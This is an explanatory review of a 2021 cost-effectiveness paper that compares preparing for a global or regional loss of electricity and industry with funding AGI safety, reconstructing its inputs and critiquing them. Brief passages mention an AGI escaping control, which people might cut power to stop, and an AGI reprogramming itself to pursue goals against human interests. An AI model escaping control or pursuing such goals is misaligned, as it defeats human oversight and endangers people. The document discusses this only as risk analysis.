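# Denkenberger, Sandberg, Tieman and Pearce (2021): comparing preparation for the loss of electricity and industry with AGI safety funding

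## What the paper asks and the ideas it relies on

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, published in the *European Journal of Futures Research* in September 2021, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared two ways to spend money on humanity's long-term future. One is to prepare for a loss of electricity and industry. The other is to add to spending on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs all human tasks at least as well as humans do. They found that the next dollar does more good on preparation in about 99% or more of their model's runs. For the last dollar of a preparation budget of some tens of millions, the result depends on whose inputs the model uses. Preparation still does more good in about 88% of runs with one set of inputs, and in about 50% with the other.

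Those percentages leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong, and the authors accept that including it would lower them. The answer also does not apply to total budgets. The authors think AGI safety is the more important cause and should get more money overall.

### The authors and the history of the work

David Denkenberger, then at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on food supply after catastrophes. Ross Tieman also worked at ALLFED. Anders Sandberg was at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. Joshua Pearce is an engineer who was at Western University in Canada by the time of publication. The Centre for Effective Altruism funded the work. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find where a given amount of money or effort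 does the most good. Sandberg also had a grant from the European Research Council, and ACEP's *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*, a notice from the Alaskan research centre where Denkenberger worked, lists ALLFED as a supporter.

ALLFED had done nearly all the direct work on preparation up to then, so it stood to gain from the conclusion. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that two of the four authors had also published on AGI safety, and that one version of the model uses opinions from outside their field. This gives some protection against biased inputs, but less against bias in what was modeled, since the authors still chose that themselves.

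The comparison grew out of a 2017 forum post by Denkenberger, also written on a Centre for Effective Altruism grant, about feeding people after a nuclear winter. The post already compared food preparation with AI safety, using AI figures from an earlier model. In 2018 he polled an audience at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco about loss of industry, though not about AI. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues then posted a draft, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, to the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites with many readers interested in such risks. One sentence in the draft claimed 99–100% confidence in the conclusion, which one reader called crazy. An author offered to present the figure as a result of the model, and the published version does so. The journal version also adds a pandemic scenario but keeps the draft's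 headline percentages. A companion paper on food after sun-blocking catastrophes came out in 2022.

### How electricity could fail

The authors model two sizes of catastrophe. In a global loss, electricity fails nearly everywhere and industry stops with it, since even extracting fossil fuels requires electric power. In a 10% loss, about a tenth of world industry stops, for example across part of a continent. Both could have much the same causes.

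Extreme solar storms have destroyed transformers connected to long power lines. The Carrington event of 1859 damaged telegraph lines, the only electrical infrastructure of its day, and a repeat could disable grids at high latitudes, which the authors treat as roughly a 10% loss. A global loss would take a stronger storm, and they cite evidence of two much stronger ones in the last 2,000 years. ALLFED has since become more cautious about storms the size of the Carrington event. Its *How catastrophes impact access to food* describes them as unlikely to cause a global loss of infrastructure directly, though they could cause widespread temporary outages with cascading effects. If the outages are temporary, the 10% case is also milder than the authors assume.

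A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that overloads electronics, like a more powerful lightning strike, but does no immediate harm to people. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) write in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, a later study that Denkenberger co-wrote, that a single detonation could affect the entire contiguous United States. A global loss of electricity would take several detonations, either in a world nuclear war or by terrorists who had gained control of weapons. Repair would be slow, because manufacturers often build large transformers to order, which takes 12 to 24 months.

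People could also attack the grid with guns or software. In 2013 snipers disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation, and repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. There is evidence that a computer virus caused a blackout in Ukraine. Both incidents were local, and it is conjecture that similar attacks could disable many grids at once. Denkenberger and colleagues call a coordinated global attack conceivable but know of no quantitative estimate of its probability.

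The last main cause is a pandemic bad enough that people stop coming to work. In the authors' account, utilities short of staff cannot repair storm damage, so small blackouts accumulate. Supply and demand on the grid drift out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and too few workers remain to restart them. Phones, the internet, water supply and fuel extraction then fail, as do deliveries of the spare parts needed for repairs. Moersdorf and colleagues add that such a disease would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19.

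People might also shut down the world's electricity on purpose, to stop an AGI that had escaped control. This route is odder than the others, and it connects the two halves of the comparison.

### Why food fails next, and why the collapse might last

Modern harvests depend on industrial fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. The world holds only a few months of stored food, so stocks would probably run out before anyone restored industry. The authors calculate that even pre-industrial yields, about 1.3 dry tons per hectare per year, could feed everyone. But many people live far from the fields, and transport would have largely stopped.

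Moersdorf and colleagues later estimated how far harvests would fall by fitting a statistical model to global data on corn, rice, soybean and wheat, then removing the industrial inputs. Depending on the crop, yields fell by 15–37% in the first year, when farmers could still ration existing stocks, and by 35–48% once those stocks had gone. Some regions lost up to 75%, while most African countries lost less. The losses are probably underestimated, since the model left out improved crop varieties for lack of usable data. Even so, more than half the harvest survives on average, which fits the view of Denkenberger and colleagues that distribution would be a large part of the problem.

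Denkenberger and colleagues consider it unlikely that a loss of industry would directly cause human extinction. Their worry is about an existential risk in the wider sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term, which covers any event that permanently and severely reduces what humanity can achieve. Hungry populations might fight, governments might fall, and cities and cooperation beyond the clan might disappear. The survivors might then fail to rebuild, for several reasons:

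- Earlier generations have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels and minerals (though landfills would hold some minerals).
- The future climate might be less stable than that of the last 10,000 years.
- Technical and economic knowledge might vanish for good.

The longer civilisation went without recovering, the more time there would be for a supervolcano or an asteroid to kill the survivors. Even after a recovery, the world could be worse if the trauma made later catastrophes such as global totalitarianism more likely, or if an AGI locked in the survivors' harsher values. The authors qualify the last point by noting that a collapse would delay AGI so much that those values might have faded by then.

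A reader of the draft objected that a catastrophe would teach people to guard against the next one. Tieman replied that survivors busy with food, water and shelter, and without their old technology, could hardly coordinate globally, and that harsh conditions might favour stable but repressive societies. He also described the reasons for non-recovery as evidence that recovery is unlikely. The model does not require recovery to be unlikely, because its mean inputs put the expected loss from a global catastrophe at only 16% of humanity's potential in one version and 7% in the other.

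### What the money would buy

Denkenberger and colleagues would prefer to strengthen the grid so that it never fails, but they cite a cost of roughly $20 billion for the United States alone and scale it up to around $100 billion for the world. That covers only solar storms and electromagnetic pulses; protection against cyber attack would cost more. Storing years' worth of food is also too expensive, and preventing nuclear war already attracts billions of dollars a year. So they propose a backup plan for life after the grid has failed, at about $30 million in one version of the model and $50 million in the other. Hardening the world's grids would cost over 3,000 times the lower figure.

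About $5 million of this pays for radio. Ten two-way shortwave stations, each with backup power, would transmit across oceans to 4,000 smaller receivers. People could connect a laptop and printer to a receiver to print the messages. About 80% of the world's population would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without a motor vehicle. Operators would keep the equipment unplugged from the grid so that a pulse could not destroy it. The first broadcast would tell people that a plan exists and that they need not panic.

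The rest would fund instructions and government planning. The instructions would cover safe water, heating, wood-burning stoves, hand tools, and how to convert a car so that cattle or horses can pull it. For food, people would plant more beans, peas and potatoes, make fertiliser from wood ash, and clear forest without chainsaws by cutting a ring of bark from each tree and burning the tree once it has dried. Governments would decide in advance where to move city dwellers.

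Much of this is theoretical, as the authors acknowledge, and the budget includes trials with people who have never farmed. At a 2018 workshop in London, Denkenberger asked small groups to imagine an electromagnetic pulse over the eastern United States, first with no preparation and then with $30 million spent on preparation beforehand. One group doubted that people would be able or willing to follow the instructions, and feared that food grown in the countryside might not reach the big cities in time, however much there was. Nobody has run the trials that would show whether people could and would follow the instructions, so the model relies on judgement about how well the package would work.

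### Why AGI safety is the yardstick

The authors chose AGI safety for the comparison because people who work on existential risk regarded AGI as the largest such risk, and because philanthropic organisations in that community gave more money to work on it than on any other. The fear is that an AGI able to do every human task could also reprogram itself, improve rapidly, and pursue goals that conflict with human interests. If preparation for a loss of industry compared well with the community's first priority, there would be a strong case for including it among the work the community funds.

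The other reason for the comparison is that a ratio to something donors already fund is easier to use than the model's direct result. The model expresses the benefit of a dollar as a fraction of the value of the whole future, some number of trillionths of a percent, and nobody has an intuition for whether that is a lot. But any error in the estimate for AGI safety carries over into the ratio, and preparation can look good simply because the benefit of AGI safety funding was underestimated. The authors point out that preparation need not beat AGI safety to deserve money, since donors also fund work on engineered pandemics and asteroids.

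### Far-future potential, random sampling and the value of a dollar

The authors measure catastrophes by how much they reduce humanity's far-future potential, the total value it could still achieve. That total could be astronomically large if people who will live a million years from now count as much as people alive today. The authors don't estimate it, but express losses as percentages of it. Extinction is a 100% loss. A catastrophe with a 10% chance of ending in extinction is an expected loss of 10%, and so is one that humanity is certain to survive but that leaves the world 10% less valuable than it would have been. For all-or-nothing outcomes, this measure is equivalent to existential risk, but it also includes partial losses, such as those from worse values.

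Since nearly every input is uncertain, the authors use Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws a random value for each input from the range that the person who set it considers plausible, calculates the benefit per dollar, and repeats. Their main version uses 32,000 draws and a refinement called median Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each distribution. They use "confidence" to mean the share of runs in which preparation has a higher benefit per dollar than AGI safety. They built the model in two different programs and got matching results, which is a good check on the arithmetic but not on the inputs.

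Most inputs follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that cannot be negative and whose estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten. The authors specify each input by its 5th percentile, which they think it has a 5% chance of falling below, and its 95th percentile, which they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The median is the square root of the product of these two values. If the percentiles are 1 and 100, the median is 10, but the mean is about 27 because rare high draws raise it much more than low draws can reduce it. If the percentiles are 1 and 10,000, the median is 100 and the mean is about 5,000, which only about one draw in twelve exceeds.

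A few extreme runs can give a very uncertain option a high mean, so a less uncertain option can do better in most runs and still have the lower mean. The authors therefore report the ratio of the two means as well as the confidence.

The value of a dollar also depends on how much has already been spent. Early money usually goes to the best opportunities, such as collecting existing instructions for farm tools and getting them to a few governments and radio owners. The average value of a budget is its total benefit divided by its cost, while the marginal value is the benefit one more dollar adds. The authors assume logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of total spending adds the same benefit and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent.

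Less than $100,000 worth of work, most of it volunteer time, had gone into preparation so far. A budget of $30 million is 300 times that. If the last dollar of the budget is worth 1, the next dollar today is worth 300, and the average dollar is worth the natural logarithm of 300, or about 5.7. The authors similarly put the next dollar at about 50 times the average and the last at about a sixth of it. The gap between their results for the next dollar and the last comes entirely from this assumed curve, not from facts about the disasters or the preparations. For AGI safety, they estimate the value of one more dollar after an expected $3 billion, which is much further along the curve.

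## How the model values preparation for a loss of industry

The formula for preparation is short:

benefit per dollar = yearly probability of the catastrophe × share of far-future potential lost × share of that loss prevented × years of effect ÷ cost

The authors calculate this once for a global loss of industry and once for a 10% loss, then add the two results. They count the cost only once because nobody can predict which region a 10% loss would hit, so the radios, instructions and government plans would have to cover the whole world in either case. The total is the value of an average dollar in the budget, before any adjustment for diminishing returns.

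Denkenberger and colleagues use two sets of inputs for the formula. Model 1 combines Denkenberger's estimates with the 2018 conference poll and a survey of researchers. Sandberg chose the inputs for Model 2. The table shows each input's mean, followed by its 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 (Sandberg) | Source for Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, global loss | 0.3% (0.01–1%) | 0.09% (0.05–0.15%) | Denkenberger |
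| Yearly probability, 10% loss | 3% (0.1–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–1%) | Denkenberger |
| Potential lost, global loss | 16% (3–30%) | 7% (5–10%) | Conference poll |
| Potential lost, 10% loss | 13% (0.03–40%) | 0.03% (0.001–0.1%) | Survey on food shortfalls |
| Share of loss prevented, global loss | 40% | 3% (1–5%) | Calculated from the poll |
| Share of loss prevented, 10% loss | 12% (3–30%) | 5% (2–10%) | Denkenberger |
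| Years of effect | 25 (10–50) | 20 (5–50) | Denkenberger |
| Cost | $30m ($10m–70m) | $50m ($5m–150m) | Denkenberger |

Another input is the share of the damage that ALLFED's work to date would prevent in a global loss of industry. It is 0.1% in Model 1 and 0.004% in Model 2, both too small to matter much. The shares are low because few people know about the work and communications might fail immediately.

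### The calculation with mean inputs

This calculation is reconstructed from the means and does not appear in the paper. In Model 2, a global loss of industry has a 0.09% chance of happening each year and would destroy 7% of humanity's potential, for an expected loss of 0.0063% per year. Preparation prevents 3% of that loss, or about 0.00019% per year. Over 20 years, this adds up to 0.0038%, and dividing by $50 million gives about 8 × 10⁻¹³ of humanity's potential per dollar.

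In Model 1, the expected loss is 0.3% × 16%, or 0.048% per year. Preparation costs $30 million and prevents 40% of that loss for 25 years, so the expected loss prevented per dollar is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is roughly 200 times the Model 2 figure. The share of the loss that preparation prevents accounts for a factor of 13, probability for 3.3, severity for 2.3, cost for 1.7 and years of effect for 1.25. If Sandberg had accepted 40% as the share prevented, the gap would have been about 16-fold.

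The models differ even more on the 10% loss. Preparing for it is worth about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar in Model 1, more than twice as much as preparing for the global loss, but only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in Model 2. So around 70% of the value of preparation in Model 1 comes from the 10% loss, which the conference audience was not asked about.

The reconstruction can be checked against the published value of having the preparation in place one year earlier, which has a mean of 0.07% of humanity's potential in Model 1 and 0.00017% in Model 2. With years and cost left out, the means above give 0.066% and 0.0002%, which is close enough given the rounding.

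Dividing by the mean cost understates the benefit per dollar, because a cheap draw raises it by more than an expensive draw reduces it. Averaging the benefit per dollar over the draws instead roughly triples Sandberg's figure, because his cost range is very wide, and raises Model 1's by about a third. This narrows the gap between the two figures for the global loss to around 100-fold.

### How likely the catastrophes are

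Solar storms are the best-studied cause of a 10% loss, but the estimates Denkenberger and colleagues cite differ widely. One puts the chance of a storm the size of the Carrington event at about 0.033% per year, or once in 3,000 years. Another puts the interval between such storms at less than a century, which would make them at least 30 times as frequent. A third gives a 0.1% chance per year of a flare 20 times as powerful as Carrington. If the 0.033% figure were right, this stronger event would be three times as common as the weaker one. A storm of about Carrington size narrowly missed the Earth in 2012.

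To estimate the chance of an electromagnetic pulse, Denkenberger, Sandberg, Tieman and Pearce (2021) start from a published estimate that full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia has a 1.7% chance per year. They argue that a pulse could be more likely, because many more pairs of countries could use one or two weapons at high altitude than could fight a full-scale war. In their companion paper on food, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues lowered the 1.7% figure to a mean of 0.76% after accounting for the 47 years that had passed without a nuclear war.

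Denkenberger and his colleagues know of no quantitative estimates for the other causes of a 10% loss. These include a coordinated cyber attack, a pandemic that significantly disrupts trade, loss of the internet, and a conventional world war that destroys a lot of industry. The 3% in Model 1 is therefore mostly a judgement.

The historical record gives a rough test of Model 1's mean annual risk of 3%. No catastrophe since the Second World War has cut off electricity to a tenth of the world's industry for long. If the risk had been 3% every year, the chance of avoiding one for the 76 years to 2021 would have been about 10%. Updating Model 1's whole distribution on those 76 years lowers its mean to about 0.6%, not far above Sandberg's 0.4%. The true figure could be higher, because the test assumes a constant risk and dependence on electricity and the internet has grown. At 0.6%, preparation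 in Model 1 would lose a little over half its total value.

The paper's only figure for a global loss is about 0.1% per year, for extreme solar storms. Sandberg's mean of 0.09% is almost the same, which leaves little probability for electromagnetic pulses, pandemics and cyber attacks unless he thinks such a storm might spare much of the grid. His range is also surprisingly narrow. He is 90% confident that his estimate is right to within a factor of three, although published rates for the better-known Carrington storms differ by a factor of 30.

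### How much of the future would be lost

The 16% for a global loss comes from the San Francisco poll. After hearing a talk, the audience estimated how much a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's far-future potential, both with current preparation and with about $30 million spent on preparation beforehand.

People chose from four ranges: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. The paper records each answer as roughly the geometric mean of its range (the square root of the product of the two ends), so an answer of 10% to 100% counts as 30%, and an answer of 1% to 10% as 3%. Each run of the model draws one of the recorded answers at random.

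Half the audience chose the top range, and their answers account for 15 of the 16 percentage points in the mean. Nearly everyone else must have chosen 1–10%, since the 5th percentile is 3%. The mean therefore depends heavily on what percentage people who chose the top range had in mind. If they meant 15% on average, the overall mean would be 9%, close to Sandberg's 7%. If they meant 50%, it would be about 26%.

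The ranges cause more trouble when the model compares the two answers. Someone who thought preparation would reduce the loss from 80% to 15% would choose the same range twice, which the model would treat as no benefit. If someone thought it would reduce the loss from 11% to 9%, the model would record a drop from 30% to 3%, a benefit of 90%. The 40% average benefit could come from a little under half the audience dropping one range while the rest chose the same range twice. The poll can't show whether those who dropped a range expected a large improvement or a small one.

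The audience had also just heard the case for preparation. At the London workshop that year, Denkenberger first listed reasons why civilisation might not recover, then asked people to estimate the long-term damage. He next told them that farming without industry could feed everyone several times over, and asked how much preparation would help. If the San Francisco talk followed the same order, it could have raised people's estimates of both the damage and the benefit of preparation.

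Model 1 takes its 13% figure for the 10% loss from the companion paper's survey, which asked about a 10% shortfall in food. ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. About eight replied, two of whom had co-written the paper.

Denkenberger et al. use a 10% loss of industry because it could cause a food shortfall of about 10%. But they also say that if the blackout hit rich countries, people there would have to eat far less meat, and the crops no longer fed to animals could make up the shortfall. It is also odd that the estimated long-term damage from losing a tenth of industry is almost as great as from losing nearly all of it. Model 1's 95th percentile is even higher for the 10% loss (40%) than for the global one (30%). Denkenberger et al. attribute this to the poll's ranges and think at least one person would have given a figure above 40% if free to do so.

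The survey's figure is over 400 times Sandberg's 0.03%. In the companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues note that his view would make sense if long-term harm grows much faster than immediate damage. That seems plausible, since unaffected countries could help with a regional disaster and would keep their own technology and institutions.

The text of the 2021 paper gives Sandberg's mean for this input as 0.4%, which looks like a slip. A lognormal distribution from 0.001% to 0.1% has a mean of about 0.03%, and the companion paper reports 0.03% for the same range. The 0.4% may have been copied from Sandberg's mean for the yearly probability of a 10% loss, which is also 0.4%. The model itself seems to use 0.03%. In the published results for Model 2, preparing for a 10% loss is worth about 30 times less than preparing for a global one. The reconstruction gives about the same ratio with 0.03%,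 but with 0.4% the difference would be less than threefold.

### How much preparation would help

The two models differ on whether preparation would prevent a larger share of the damage in a regional or a global catastrophe, and the argument for each is reasonable. Denkenberger expects preparation to prevent 12% of the damage from a regional 10% loss, compared with the poll's 40% for a global loss, because other countries would send aid, leaving less for preparation to add. Sandberg thinks that aid would make the plans more likely to work, so he estimates that preparation would prevent 5% of the damage in the regional case and 3% in the global one.

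If the later harvest estimates by Moersdorf and colleagues are right, farming instructions matter less than getting food and people to the same place. But Denkenberger and colleagues say that plans to relocate people from cities would need negotiations and commitments in advance to be politically feasible, and $30 million may not buy those. This favours an input nearer Sandberg's 3%. The radio network could still be worth a lot if the main danger is panic and a breakdown of cooperation.

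How long the preparation would stay useful is less controversial. Shortwave radios have few moving parts and can last for decades, and instructions for hand tools don't go out of date. Government plans are less durable because officials leave, so some of the money would pay to train their replacements. However, AGI could shorten the period of benefit. According to the companion paper, AGI would make food preparation useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology for surviving a catastrophe. The same applies to preparation for a loss of industry. If AGI arrived after 10 years, Model 1's 25 years of benefit would shrink by 60%.

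### Who chose the inputs

ALLFED has a stake in the conclusion, so it matters how much of the model's input came from outsiders. In Model 1, outsiders estimated the damage from a global loss of industry and the benefit of preparing for one, and gave most of the answers about food shortfalls. Denkenberger chose both probabilities, the benefit of preparing for a 10% loss, the years and the cost. The inputs from Sandberg, a co-author who did not work at ALLFED, make preparation look far less valuable.

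One would expect that pattern if working on a remedy makes people optimistic about it. But the most favorable input, the 40%, came from the conference audience. A poll of people who had not just heard the talk, or of engineers who run power grids, would have been better evidence.

### Moral hazard, and whether a loss of industry could help

A backup plan might make a catastrophe more likely, because people who know about the plan might put less effort into protecting the grid. The authors call this moral hazard. The plan could also make a catastrophe less likely, since terrorists who want to destroy civilisation might not attack if they knew it could survive. In Model 1, moral hazard can therefore change the effectiveness of preparation by about 3% in either direction, with a mean of zero. Model 2 doesn't include it.

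This omission is fairly important for Model 2. If preparation prevents only 3% of the damage from a global loss, a plan that made the loss 3% more likely (0.093% per year instead of 0.09%) would cancel the benefit. In Model 1, the probability would have to rise by about two thirds to cancel it.

A LessWrong reader of the draft suggested that losing industry might improve the long-term future. The reader argued that safety research needs supercomputers much less than work on making AI more capable does, so a collapse would give safety researchers time to catch up. In the reader's view, a delay of a thousand years would matter little compared with everything humanity could achieve afterwards. The reader also suggested hiding a supercomputer in a time capsule, but did not want to encourage anyone to cause a collapse.

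Denkenberger agreed that a benefit was possible and said one could adjust the moral hazard input to include it. But a world without industry would be more exposed to supervolcanoes and asteroids, and it could support far fewer safety researchers, who would be doing mathematics on paper. If cities and wider cooperation also collapsed, there would be no safety research.

Denkenberger's reply is persuasive about a full collapse, but the moral hazard range of plus or minus 3% is far too narrow to represent the objection. The damage inputs can't represent it either, because they are lognormal and so never negative. For a global loss of industry to do no net harm, the delay to AGI would have to be worth about 7% of humanity's potential on Sandberg's inputs, or 16% on the poll's. Even someone who believed the delay was worth that much would have a reason to want preparation. It would not switch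 the supercomputers back on, but it could keep people fed and cooperating, which they would need in order to use the extra time for safety research.

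## How the model values AGI safety, and its probability of AI catastrophe

The probability that AGI will cause a catastrophe is part of the AGI submodel, which estimates the benefit per dollar spent on AGI safety. The main text of the 2021 paper doesn't state this probability, and Denkenberger didn't ask the San Francisco audience for one. Denkenberger and colleagues describe the submodel in one paragraph. They use it in Model 1 and Model 2, so Model 2 compares Sandberg's view of preparation with other people's view of AI.

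### Where the submodel came from

The submodel started as part of the Oxford Prioritisation Project. *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, by Sittler and Jacob L, describes the project as a research group that ran from January to May 2017 and tried to find the best use for £10,000. Sindy Li wrote the project's model of donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AGI safety. Li's model drew on an earlier one by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute.

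The £10,000 went to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, rather than to MIRI. One commenter on the project's *four quantitative models aggregation and final decision* thought this was because the group started with a strong prior belief that no organisation could do as much good as the MIRI model implied, and the estimate for MIRI was too uncertain to shift that belief much.

Denkenberger and colleagues apply no such discount to the AGI estimate or the estimates for preparation. A discount would reduce the most uncertain estimates most, so Model 1's case for preparation would weaken most. In that model, the 95th percentile of preparation's benefit per dollar is 8,000 times the 5th. The ratio is 600 for AGI safety and 80 for preparation in Model 2.

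Denkenberger first used the Oxford model, unchanged, in his 2017 post about food. By his account, it implied about a 4% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, after allowing for all the safety work people will do. The 95th percentile was 7%, and he acknowledged that some people would put the risk higher. He was surprised that the model made AI safety look less uncertain than food preparation. It is unclear from the main text of the 2021 paper whether he and his co-authors kept these values.

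They later defended the choice of model by saying that the model was the only credible, publicly available one of its kind. But in 2017 Denkenberger had named a model by Michael Dickens as another possible comparison and left that comparison for future work.

### From the risk of catastrophe to the benefit of a dollar

The companion paper *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the submodel in much more detail. The benefit per dollar there is about twice as high as in the 2021 paper, so some inputs must differ. The table shows the 2022 inputs, which are the best available guide to the 2021 version.

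| Input | Mean (5th–95th percentile) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from all causes, next 100 years | 16% (2.3–38%) | Published estimates, including Martin Rees and Toby Ord |
| Share of that risk due to AGI | 26% (6.4–58%) | Many researchers' belief that AGI is the dominant risk |
| Risk from AGI, estimated directly | 8% (0.8–20%) | Oxford model, raised by the authors |
| Safety researchers by the time of risky AGI | 500 (90–1,000) | Not explained |
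| Further share of bad outcomes averted if safety work doubled | 3% (0.1–10%) | Not explained |
| Researchers eventually gained per researcher added now | 2.3 (0.75–5) | Not explained |
| Cost of a researcher's whole career | $6m ($3m–10m) | Oxford model, raised by the authors |

The three inputs marked "not explained" are in the part of the model that Cotton-Barratt and Dewey designed. The companion paper doesn't make clear who chose the values or on what evidence.

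The paper first estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe, using two methods. One multiplies the total existential risk by the share due to AGI, which gives about 4%. The other is a direct estimate of 8%. The paper gives the first method two thirds of the weight because splitting the question into two parts forces more thought. The weighted average is about 5.5% over 100 years. The model treats an AI catastrophe as the loss of all humanity's potential, so the expected loss is also about 5.5% of that potential.

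The 26% share looks low for a risk that is supposed to be dominant. Denkenberger et al. say their 16% total agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), but Ord puts the risk from AI alone at about 10% over the next century, or some 60% of his total. If they had also used Ord's figure for AI's share, the first method would have given around 10%, and the weighted average would have been about 9%.

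The model then estimates how much of this risk one more researcher would remove. Denkenberger et al. assume that 500 people will be working on safety by the time risky AGI arrives, and that doubling the total amount of work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. That is an average of 0.006% for each of the 500 extra people. With logarithmic returns, the first extra person averts about 1.4 times this average, or 0.0084%.

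The model also assumes that each person who joins now eventually brings in others, for a total of 2.3 researchers. This raises the effect to about 0.019% of the bad outcomes. The authors admit that the calculation is generous to AGI safety, because it leaves out the cost of paying the extra 1.3 researchers.

Multiplying 0.019% by the 5.5% risk gives about 0.001% of humanity's potential per researcher. Dividing that by $6 million gives 1.8 × 10⁻¹² per dollar. This estimate, reconstructed from the means, falls within the companion paper's published range of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1 × 10⁻¹¹.

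The 3% is the least certain of these numbers, with a 100-fold range that is the widest of any input. It depends on how hard it is to make AGI safe. If it is easy, the first 500 people will probably manage it, and if it is nearly impossible, another 500 won't help much. Extra work changes the outcome only in the cases between, and nobody knows how likely those are.

The comparison also counts AI risk over a century, but Model 1 includes only 25 years of benefit from preparation. Denkenberger and colleagues justify the longer period partly by treating safety spending as an investment in a whole career. They think this choice probably disadvantages preparation, even though AGI would cut preparation's benefits short.

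### What changed in 2021

Denkenberger and colleagues list four major changes to the Oxford model:

- They raised the cost of a researcher. A reply in the forum thread *quant model for ai safety donations* gives the original figure as $1.8 million per career, with a range of $1 million to $3 million.
- They chose "better behaved" probability distributions.
- They removed one of the methods of calculation. This may have been a second estimate of what each researcher achieves, since the companion paper still has two methods for the risk but only one for the researchers.
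- They calculated the effect of the next researcher instead of the average one.

The last change can raise or lower the estimate, depending on which average it replaces. In a comment on another model, *expected ethical value of a career in ai safety*, a reader pointed out that a new researcher should be expected to add less than the average researcher in the whole field, since the first 500 people do more than half the work of 1,000. The Oxford model instead averaged over the people still to be added, and the first of them is worth more than each later one.

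According to the 2021 paper, the four changes together roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness of AGI safety and made it much more uncertain. However, the published ranges seem inconsistent with a doubling. Denkenberger's 2017 range was 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of humanity's potential per dollar, and the new range is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹². The geometric mean of the endpoints fell 20-fold, from about 4 × 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻¹³.

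The doubling probably refers to the mean, which was 8 × 10⁻¹² in 2017. The 2021 paper doesn't state the mean, but its other results imply that it is roughly 10⁻¹¹. On Sandberg's inputs, the average dollar spent on preparation is worth about 2.4 × 10⁻¹², which the paper reports as 0.2 times the mean for AGI safety. Model 1's results imply a similar mean for AGI safety. This mean is about twice the 95th percentile, so fewer than one run in 20 reaches it, and a few very large draws must be raising it.

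One possible cause is the number of researchers, which follows a normal distribution in the companion paper. With those percentiles, about 2% of draws would fall below zero, and others would land just above it, where a single recruit multiplies the size of the field. Unless the model sets a minimum, the mean depends on how close to zero the draws happen to fall. The companion paper's published ratios also imply a mean for AGI safety above the 95th percentile, at about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is roughly ten times the figure reconstructed here from mean inputs.

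The enormous draws affect the ratio of means far more than they affect the confidence, which depends mostly on the typical value of AGI safety. That value is much lower than in the 2017 version.

Denkenberger and his co-authors did not test how sensitive their results were to any input in the AGI submodel, because the Oxford project had already covered the uncertainties. But the Oxford project could not have covered the effect of changes they made later.

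### What the $3 billion stands for

In 2017, Denkenberger guessed that the total committed to AGI safety would reach $3 billion, including the value of volunteers' time. He noted that OpenAI already had about $1 billion. Counting all of that money as safety funding was generous, since OpenAI spends heavily on making AI more capable.

The assumption of $3 billion in expected funding seems to enter the model through the size of the field, because 500 researchers at $6 million each cost exactly $3 billion. It is not an input to any of the steps above, so changing it means changing the number of researchers. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would be worth ten times as much if expected funding were only $300 million, and a tenth as much if it were $30 billion.

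In the companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues call $3 billion conservative because donors had already pledged over $1 billion. They put current spending at about $10 million a year, the same figure Denkenberger used in 2017. At that rate the field would take 300 years to spend $3 billion, so the assumption always relied on rapid growth.

Much of that growth has now happened. The UK government's AI Security Institute alone had a budget of £66 million a year in 2025, several times the $10 million that the companion paper gives for the whole field. AI companies also pay for a lot of safety research, though the total depends on whether one counts research that also improves their products, such as making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably. At $300 million a year, the field would spend $3 billion in a decade. If the eventual total is much larger, the model overvalues the next dollar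 for AGI safety.

Denkenberger and colleagues include the money they expect others to give to AGI safety in future, but for preparation they count only the roughly $100,000 already spent. If governments or other donors would eventually fund the radios and plans anyway, a dollar given today would mainly bring the work forward, and would be worth less than the paper's figure for the next dollar. Doing the work sooner still has some value, since the grid could fail next year. But a like-for-like comparison would include expected future funding for both.

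### Later estimates of the risk

In this model, the benefit per dollar of AGI safety is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. More recent estimates of that probability are mostly higher than the estimates of 4% from 2017 and 5.5% from 2022, though they differ in what they measure.

The closest match in period and definition is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In answer to one question, researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The model's 5.5% is a mean, so the fair comparison is with the survey's mean, which is more than twice as high.

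In 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave an estimate almost twice as high as the model's. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that he personally put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, although he considered current models low-risk. His estimate is higher even though it covers a tenth of the model's period and includes only extinction, whereas the model also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential.

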